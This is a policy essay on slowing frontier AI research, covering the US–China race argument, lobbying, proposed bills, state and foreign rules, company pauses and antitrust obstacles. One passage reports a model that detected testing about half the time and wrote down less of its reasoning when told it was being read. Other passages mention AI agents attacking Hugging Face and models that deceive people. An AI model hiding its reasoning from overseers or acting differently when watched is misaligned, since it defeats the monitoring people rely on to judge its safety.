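American politicians' most common reason for not slowing AI research is the fear of falling behind another country. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

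In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei imagines a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million assigned to military strategy, 10 million to designing weapons and 10 million to making drones. He thinks a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. Amodei runs one of the companies that would build this data centre, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but he also wants the government to be able to block dangerous models.

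Slower research could also make a country safer from its rivals. As Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI capability the way spies count missiles, so two countries might each believe they would win a war. Governments in a race might also be tempted to let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons, and a country that expected to fall permanently behind might attack while it still could. Rendall and colleagues doubt anyone would start such a war now, partly because most leaders still treat superintelligence as science fiction.

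Governments also want the growth AI might bring. US output is about $30 trillion a year, and the federal government collects roughly 17% of it. If better AI made the economy 1% larger, the Treasury would receive about $50 billion more each year at current tax rates. But most federal revenue comes from taxes on what people earn, so the Treasury could lose money if AI replaced many workers and the government did not tax the companies that profited. Amodei suggests using taxes on those companies or on capital gains to support people who lose their jobs.

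A slowdown would only delay this growth. But politicians have a reason to mind the delay, since the next government might get the credit. They also care about share prices, which would react immediately. Trump sees the AI industry as an engine of the stock market, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

Voters seem to want more caution. In a September 2026 poll by AP and the research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey from earlier that year in which 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans.

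In November 2026, the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Some of them may have been thinking about their electricity bills rather than extinction. It is also easy to tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast when the question does not mention the downsides of a slowdown. These results are good evidence that politicians can support regulation without losing votes, but weaker evidence that voters would stand by a politician who slowed AI research and was then blamed for a recession.

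A politician who prevents a catastrophe may get no credit, because nobody can see the catastrophe that did not happen. Politicians are therefore tempted to hope that somebody else will deal with the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025), describe meeting policymakers who thought the companies had their AI under control, and people in the companies who thought regulation would solve the problem.

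### Lobbyists, customers and shareholders

AI companies have more money at stake in these decisions than almost any voter does. In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped a Biden-era rule that would have limited how many AI chips more than 100 countries could buy. Foreign governments and chipmakers had complained about the rule, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then lobbied the administration for months, and in December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

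The industry has also resisted controls on its models. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, suggested that the government could approve AI models the way it approves medicines. Technology companies objected, as did others in the White House, and the order Trump signed in June asked companies to share their models voluntarily, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. The timing suggests that lobbying worked, but Hassett's opponents inside the White House might have won without it.

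The AI industry also spends money directly on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger rules. AI companies therefore do not all lobby for the same policies, although a rule that Anthropic pays to promote could still suit it better than its competitors.

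Governments also have a stake in AI, because they buy it and own shares in the companies that make it possible. In August 2025 the US government acquired about a tenth of Intel, one of the chipmakers whose shares fell when AI leaders called for a slowdown a year later. When Trump allowed sales of H200 chips to China, he said the government would take 25% of the proceeds. The government would therefore earn money from sales that help Chinese companies train AI, which it says it wants to prevent.

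Trump has intervened on Nvidia's behalf in other ways. Huang resigned in November 2026 over his relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after pressure from Trump and Vice President Vance. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia shares linked to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family affected his decisions about the company. Lutnick's department decides which chips Nvidia may export, and it would run the new regulator under all three main AI bills in Congress.

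The government is also a customer, which can create a different conflict. The Defense Department has been fighting Anthropic in court since February 2026 to label the company a "supply chain risk", after a dispute over a contract for classified work. In June the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two best models. The Center for American Progress accepts in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the restrictions may have been legitimate, but argues that the earlier dispute gives people reason to doubt that they were. The think tank is a frequent critic of Trump, but the problem would exist under any president. If officials can punish a supplier by calling its model dangerous, companies and voters may not believe them when a model really is dangerous.

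### Do companies plan further ahead than politicians?

Some people argue that companies are better than governments at thinking about the distant future, because the price of an asset reflects what it will earn later. For example, a farm that earns $100,000 a year is worth $2 million at an interest rate of 5%. A farmer about to retire could exhaust the soil to make an extra $200,000 in his final season, but if this halved the farm's later earnings, he would have to sell it for $1 million less. He therefore has a financial reason to preserve the soil for future owners. A president in a final term has no similar asset to sell, and may leave long-term problems to a successor.

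A farm's sale price gives the farmer a reason to protect the soil only because he owns it. If his pesticides poisoned a river and cost people downstream $3 million, his farm would sell for the same amount unless they could make him pay. Similarly, an AI company's value may reflect its profits in 2040, but it leaves out most of the harm that extinction would do to everyone else. Profits in the very distant future also add little to the company's value. At a discount rate of 10%, a dollar of profit in 50 years is worth less than one cent today.

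The argument is also too pessimistic about politicians. If they cared only about their remaining time in office, they would never build railways or fund basic research. Voters have children and expect to live past the next election, and parties want to win after their current leaders retire.

Short terms in office may not matter much to whether leaders curb AI research. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that if progress continued for another year or two, companies would probably have AI as capable as his "country of geniuses". Trump's term ends in January 2029, so he could still be president when the most dangerous decisions are made. If he does not act, it may be because he doubts the danger or cares more about other things, rather than because he expects to leave office before the harm occurs.

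### "We cannot slow down because China will not"

This argument comes up in nearly every debate about slowing American AI research. It depends on four claims:

1. China is close behind the United States.
2. China would not slow down if the United States did.
3. It is safe, or at least safer, for the United States to be first.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the extra risk from racing.

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot make frontier models and have found ways around American restrictions. Until November 2026, Chinese developers could rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, a loophole the Commerce Department has now tried to close. The Center for American Progress nevertheless says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead.

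A lead over China gives the United States some time to slow down. If China were six months behind, a six-week delay would use up about a quarter of the lead. It might use up less, because followers partly catch up by copying or stealing what the leaders discover, and they would have less to copy if the leaders slowed down. But a lead of a few months would not allow a pause of several years, so the argument that China would catch up is much stronger against a long pause than against a short delay.

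It is harder to know whether China would slow down too. A promise to do so would mean little if nobody could check it, and a government might be able to hide a training run. As algorithms improve, developers will need less specialised hardware, which will make cheating easier. An American president who stopped first would rely on the goodwill of a secretive government.

Rendall and colleagues find little public evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence. They see less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. They also cite the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that almost all of the story that China is racing came from people and organisations linked to the United States. Technology companies did much of the lobbying that promoted this story, and they benefit when politicians believe it.

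The American government has not always acted as if it believed it was in a race for survival with China over AI. By May 2026 it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, which it would have been unlikely to do if it had believed this. None of the chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia later stopped H200 shipments.

China might start racing if it became convinced that the United States was, and Chinese officials can cite Trump's own words as evidence that America will not slow down. Nobody has tested whether they would respond to American restraint, so confidence either way is unjustified.

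Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best case for being first. In 2024 he argued that a country with a comfortable lead could give up some of it to make its AI safe, while a country barely ahead could not do so without risking its lead. If somebody will build superintelligence regardless, it is better for the most careful developer to build it first.

Racing for a lead works only if the leader eventually slows down, and whoever wins the lead may be reluctant to give it up. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has promised "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about alignment. An AI system that escaped human control would be just as dangerous if Americans had built it, and one that obeyed its owners could still help an American leader become a dictator. To justify racing, its supporters need to show that American developers would be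 safer than Chinese ones by enough to offset the danger that racing adds, which they cannot do just by showing which country has better chips.

The last claim is about values as well as facts. Amodei fears that powerful AI could let an autocratic government repress its people permanently. If China used a lead in AI to impose such a system on the world, billions of people might never be free again, so it is reasonable to accept some extra danger to prevent that. But a lead might not bring such power. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countries could protect their nuclear weapons even against superintelligence, and others expect spies to erase any lead quickly.

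A simple formula shows what people need to believe. Let r be the amount by which a slowdown reduces the chance of extinction, and q the amount by which it raises the chance that China takes the lead. If E is the harm from extinction and L is the harm from a Chinese lead, the United States should slow down when:

r × E > q × L

Suppose a slowdown would reduce the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point but make a Chinese lead 20 points more likely. Racing is then better if a Chinese lead would be more than one-twentieth as bad as extinction, and many people who fear permanent dictatorship would agree that it is. If the slowdown reduced the risk of extinction by 5 points and made a Chinese lead 10 points more likely, racing would be better only if a Chinese lead were more than half as bad as extinction. Far fewer people would accept that.

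People in India or Brazil would also die in an extinction, but they may care much less than Americans about which of the two countries leads. The argument might therefore persuade an American voter without giving a Brazilian any reason to accept the risk.

The four claims support one another less than it may seem. China could be close and still agree to slow down, and even if it would refuse, racing could still be unsafe. The argument is a reasonable objection to a long American pause with no attempt to involve China, but a poor one to using a few weeks of an existing lead or asking China what it would accept. Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed an emergency channel to China for serious AI incidents, like the Cold War hotline to Moscow, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

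### What governments can stop

A government may be able to stop a training run, or only to block the finished model or find out about it. The table shows what governments could do as of early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Can the state stop a training run? | What else can it do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | In force | Not directly at home, but it can deny chips to foreign developers | Restrict who may use a model |
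| White House testing framework | Voluntary and unpublished | No | See models before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Yes in the July version, if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Require audits and incident reports |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Not by refusing a licence, which applies to release | Refuse to approve a model |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft | It could limit how fast capability grows, or the resources used | Block release and place evaluators inside companies |
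| Sanders-Casar ban | Proposed | Yes, if the run would produce superintelligence | Ban the use of superintelligence |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Enacted | No | Require safety plans and incident reports |
| EU AI Act | In force | It has no clear power to | Restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |
| China's generative AI rules | In force | No | Check services before public launch |

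### Trump's words and his administration's actions

On 14 September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown, Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that could bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Later that month he agreed to a voluntary safety accord with AI and chip companies, which he called "morally binding".

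Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". He had earlier dismissed the danger and now accepted that somebody should manage it, but he still did not want a law that would force companies to slow down.

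His administration had already done more than these statements suggest. On 2 June, Trump signed an order that created a voluntary system for testing frontier models but explicitly did not authorise compulsory licensing. As Just Security, an online law journal, explained, the government could not have required licences without a law to support it. Ten days later, the Commerce Department instead used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic.

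Anthropic responded by blocking everyone's access. The department had acted after Amazon and other companies warned that users could get around the models' safeguards, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Less than three weeks later, Lutnick lifted the controls. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

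On 26 June, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It released the model widely only after officials agreed in July. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), FAI, a think tank that favours technological innovation, agreed with the Center for American Progress that this was in effect a licensing system. Companies cannot easily challenge rules they cannot read. The administration had still not published its framework by 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

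These controls took effect after Anthropic had trained the models. A similar order might disrupt a training run by forcing foreign researchers off the project, but this would be a clumsy way to stop one, and the company could continue with its American staff. The US government has more direct power over training in China because it can block chip sales there. It can therefore do more to slow Chinese research, which it fears losing to, than American research.

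### Three bills and a ban

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each of the three main proposals in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ in how early the government could act.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). The July version would let the commerce secretary suspend development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", but the secretary might find it hard to show that a catastrophe was imminent while a model was still being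 trained. Trahan's revised version would add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, but it still sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally supported it.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff does not trust voluntary promises because there is "too much profit motive", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A company that was denied a licence would lose its revenue from the model, so it might be less willing to train another like it. But the licence would not cover a company's internal use of a model before release.

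The SAFE AI Act deals with that stage most directly. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, could limit how fast a company's models improved or the resources used to develop them. It could also require meaningful human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would allow the center to ban fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the bill would not apply for 18 months. If Amodei's forecast is right, companies might have the AI that the bill is meant to control before then.

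The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance, or that could dominate humans, for example by overthrowing the US government. The government could use this law to stop a training run, but it would have to predict what the model would be able to do, which companies often learn only after training. Matching human performance is also a much lower bar than most definitions of superintelligence set.

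Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down powerful AI systems after a serious incident. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. But the bill covers only systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents in structured tests. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began in a test with an unreleased model. The bill might therefore not have covered the event that prompted it.

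A company that defied an emergency order under this bill would pay a fine of up to $20 million a day. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $184 million a day, so it could pay the maximum fine with about a ninth of its revenue.

The new Congress will find it easier to hold hearings on these bills than to pass them. Democrats will have 56 of the 100 senators, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of each house. Even if every Democrat voted to override, about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join them, and the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican sponsor.

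### What state laws reveal

California, New York and Illinois have acted faster than Congress. Their laws require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. California's law has applied since January 2026 and gives companies 15 days to report an incident. New York's applies from January 2027 and gives them 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported that Illinois will also require independent audits from 2028.

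None of these laws lets a state stop a training run. But California requires companies to send it regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, so officials may learn of a danger before the public does. Amodei says Anthropic supported these laws when nobody knew exactly what the risks would look like, hoping the information would help legislators write better rules later. He now thinks transparency is not enough.

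The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws, partly by arguing that a patchwork of state rules would weaken America's ability to lead "the global AI race", according to Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump's AI Moratorium* (2026). In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding. But a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and Congress has not done so either. Publishing a safety plan also seems unlikely to make the United States lose its lead.

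### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold than the FRONTIER Act. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a systemic risk. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, so the Commission may hear about a large training run before it finishes. Developers must also test these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them and to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

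However, the Act generally exempts research and development before a model goes on sale. Most frontier training also happens outside Europe. The Commission could threaten to cut an American company off from its European customers, but it could not shut down a data centre in Texas.

European governments also worry about being left behind. In 2025 the Commission welcomed the end of Biden's limits on chip exports, because it wanted EU countries to be free to buy as many advanced chips as they liked. That November, it proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment. International meetings have also shifted their focus from safety towards investment and adoption, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

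Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The rules are partly about censorship. They do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese laboratory could train a far more capable model for its own use without asking permission under these rules.

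The Chinese government has more informal power over its companies than the American government does, and could probably stop a training run if its leaders wanted to. So far it has put more effort into spreading AI than into limiting it. A national plan from August 2025 aims for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. This fits Rendall and colleagues' view that China is not concentrating on superintelligence. But a country that uses AI everywhere will also have more data, customers and money for building better models.

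## What one company's restraint achieves, and what an agreement adds

As of early December 2026, no government had limited how fast its companies could improve their AI models. The only such limits were ones that companies had placed on themselves. Rival companies could instead agree on a common limit, or governments could agree to impose one on all their companies.

| Restraint | Whom it binds | Who can check it | How it is likely to fail |
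|---|---|---|---|
| One company acts alone | Itself, for as long as it chooses | Its staff, and any outside evaluators it lets in | Rivals carry on, or the company changes its mind |
| Companies agree | The companies that sign | Evaluators, if the agreement gives them access | A rival stays out or cheats, or a court strikes the agreement down |
| States agree | Every company under the signatories' laws | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | A state hides a project or withdraws |

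### Two companies that held back

OpenAI planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026. On 28 September it halted the rollout because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only a few weeks longer. Shelving a release also doesn't stop a company's own researchers from using the model to help build the next one.

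OpenAI also stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and do more tests after finding that a new Astra model was extremely good at hacking, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), a podcast transcript from a career-advice charity. Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway. Since 2025, the company's safety framework has also allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

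On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

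Outsiders cannot easily check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

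The best evidence that the delay is real is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, in which it told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Investors can sue a company that lies in its prospectus, so Tech Trenches, though otherwise scornful of the announcement, believes that Anthropic did delay something.

### How much six weeks is worth

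Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair description of what Anthropic gives up, since a company with a three-month lead would lose half of it. AI models' abilities on software engineering tasks seem to double every seven months, according to Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement*, so a rival that kept up that pace would improve by about 15% in six weeks.

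The public has more reason to care about how much later dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, put this at a median of only two to three days. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, whose judgement of the danger Gan used. His estimate comes from the group's own model of how AI speeds up AI research, which estimates when dangerous capabilities would arrive with and without the delay. The model's inputs are very uncertain, so it produces a wide spread of results, and the median is the middle one.

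The estimate assumes that Anthropic delays pretraining but continues its other research. Researchers would therefore have better methods in January than in November and start the delayed run from a better design. This is probably why 42 days shrink to two or three.

Amodei wrote in a note to his essay that smaller-scale research had continued and would offset some of the delay but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Lifland's figure implies that this research would offset more than nine-tenths of the delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay, and nobody can compare the forecast with what would have happened if Anthropic had not waited. But even if the true delay were five times Lifland's figure, it would be about two weeks.

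Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. The wait does not apply to safety research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. Researchers have used the AI Futures Project's models to estimate how much such waits would delay three milestones. The figures for superintelligence come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), and the others come from Lifland.

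| Wait before a new model may help build the next | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | – |

The total delay can exceed a single wait because each new generation of models adds another. It is still modest, because researchers meanwhile work with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also rest on the generous assumption that it would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement.

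In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait would provide about a sixth of a year. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wants the car to stop, and after the second essay he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that Amodei was offering to slow down to 85 km/h.

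### Whether rivals follow

Amodei argues that a careful company can improve the whole industry through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When somebody accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. thezvi likes this but suspects some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

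OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but there is less evidence that companies copy each other in slowing down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, after Amodei's first call for slower progress, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after that call. Releases are a poor measure of research speed, because companies may have finished the work months earlier, but they are what rivals can see.

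One reader of StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic's refusal to stop altogether. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if somebody else does. If Anthropic stops and the others carry on, the chance of a good outcome falls by 20 percentage points. This is the same reasoning as Tan's "saviour premium", and it is no argument against a rule that would stop every company. In Gan's model, a company that slowed down alone achieved only 27% of the reduction in risk that a common rule would.

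### The calls for a common limit

At the end of July 2026, staff at the AI companies signed an open letter asking for the means to slow down together. Counts of the signatories range from 1,134 to more than 1,300. They wanted governments to be able to pace frontier AI, which is a milder request than slowing it immediately. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI responded that "at some point in the future" AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. That left the company free to say that the time had not come.

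Six weeks later, Amodei (2026) said in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it had. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

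In 2023, Amodei had seen little point in a pause, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of later models from the models of the time. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he now expected researchers to learn a great deal from extra time with them. This answers the objection that delay only postpones the danger, provided companies spend the time on safety.

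He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, as some banks do with their regulators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

People who replied disagreed about whether he was asking for too much or too little. Trump called the fears a hoax. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, although he preferred "pacing" to "pause". The same discussion covered the cancer cures that would be lost to an eighteen-month pause. That is a serious objection for anyone who thinks that AI will soon cure diseases and that the risk of catastrophe is small.

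In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and their colleagues take a position between these. They are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks, but they propose deciding in advance how much automation of AI research is dangerous. If companies exceeded that level, governments would encourage them to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to wider use of existing models.

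### What the companies have agreed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies joined on 29 September 2026, requires safety controls and audits but does not limit the speed of research. Amodei says it also advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would risk embarrassment but not a fine.

The accord could still make a later limit easier to enforce. If companies promised to wait 60 days before using a new model for research, somebody would have to be inside each company to check. Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in, but thezvi reports that neither has given them an employee's full access, because both have trade secrets to protect. An evaluator who sees only what a company chooses to show could miss a breach.

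A common limit also needs a measure that every company can apply. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, while a better model that always gives it a one-in-five chance has a perplexity of 5. Developers would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until researchers had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

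Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, does not show whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing, and misses improvements made after pretraining. Nobody knows how low it can go, either. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could cheat, for example with a model that never uses the letter Z. It would be very bad at predicting ordinary text, so it could stay within the limit, but it could be extremely capable at everything else. Larsen, Lifland and Westover would still welcome a perplexity limit as one part of a larger set of rules.

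UA.News reported that a few hours after Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI leaders Altman and Brockman proposed a different kind of ceiling, with flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

Amodei wants a government agency to set capability thresholds, and wants models blocked if they cross them without matching improvements in safety. He proposed no specific values, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Lifland prefers a cap on the compute that companies may use for AI research. Compute is a cruder measure, but it is easier to measure accurately because officials can count chips. Lifland thinks that deciding whether a model is safe enough unavoidably involves contested judgement calls.

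### When rivals may agree to slow down

Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". In the United States, the main obstacle is the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts normally condemn an agreement to fix prices or limit output without asking whether it did any good. They judge most other agreements by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

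A promise by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic not to release better models before July would look much like a limit on output. An agreement to develop a shared test for dangerous capabilities would probably be lawful if each company remained free to move at its own speed.

Good intentions are a weak defence under US antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, and only Congress can decide otherwise. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they defended an agreement to slow down on the grounds that racing is dangerous.

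Agreements between competitors to do less research also warrant suspicion. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the country's large carmakers, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting it. If the allegation was true, their agreement left the public breathing dirtier air.

A company can legally decide on its own to slow down, even if it hopes that others will follow. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors does not by itself show that they have an agreement. Companies may also lobby together for a law that would slow them all. If Congress passed one, they would slow down by obeying it and would not need an agreement.

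On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, the Associated Press reported. Under *Twombly*, the case is weak if the leaders only published their opinions within a few days of one another, but much stronger if private messages show that they agreed on dates. The lawsuit could discourage cooperation even if it fails. A company that loses such a case pays three times the damage, so cautious lawyers may tell executives not to discuss a slowdown at all.

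Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver of antitrust law for safety talks. The best reason to grant one is that some executives may be willing to slow down only if their rivals do too. Hassabis and Amodei both said in January that they would favour a pause on that condition. They cannot easily find out whether others mean it without discussing when they would stop, for how long and who would check. Congress may also take longer to pass a limit on the pace of AI research than the companies would take to agree on one.

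However, executives allowed to meet in private to discuss a slowdown could also discuss prices and salaries. They would also choose the pace that suited their companies, which in Fudenberg and Koh's low-risk case would be full speed, however much danger the public faced. Altman said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

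The Justice Department can already tell companies whether it would sue over a proposed plan. That might be enough for shared tests or better security, which are likely to be lawful anyway. It would be less useful for a limit on how fast companies develop AI, because a letter from the department would not stop chatbot subscribers from suing. Companies would need Congress to pass a law protecting them from those suits, and Congress could use that law to set the limit itself.

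### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, suspects the frontier companies' motives for wanting such a law. Freedom Bunker reported his argument that regulating companies that can afford "armies of lawyers" would let them write the rules and shut everyone else out. He also complained that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it.

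Part of the reply is that, as Diario TI explains, Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies. Argil could go on making video software without hiring an auditor. But a company about to reach the frontier would suddenly need to pay for risk assessments, tests and evaluators, which its larger rivals could afford much more easily.

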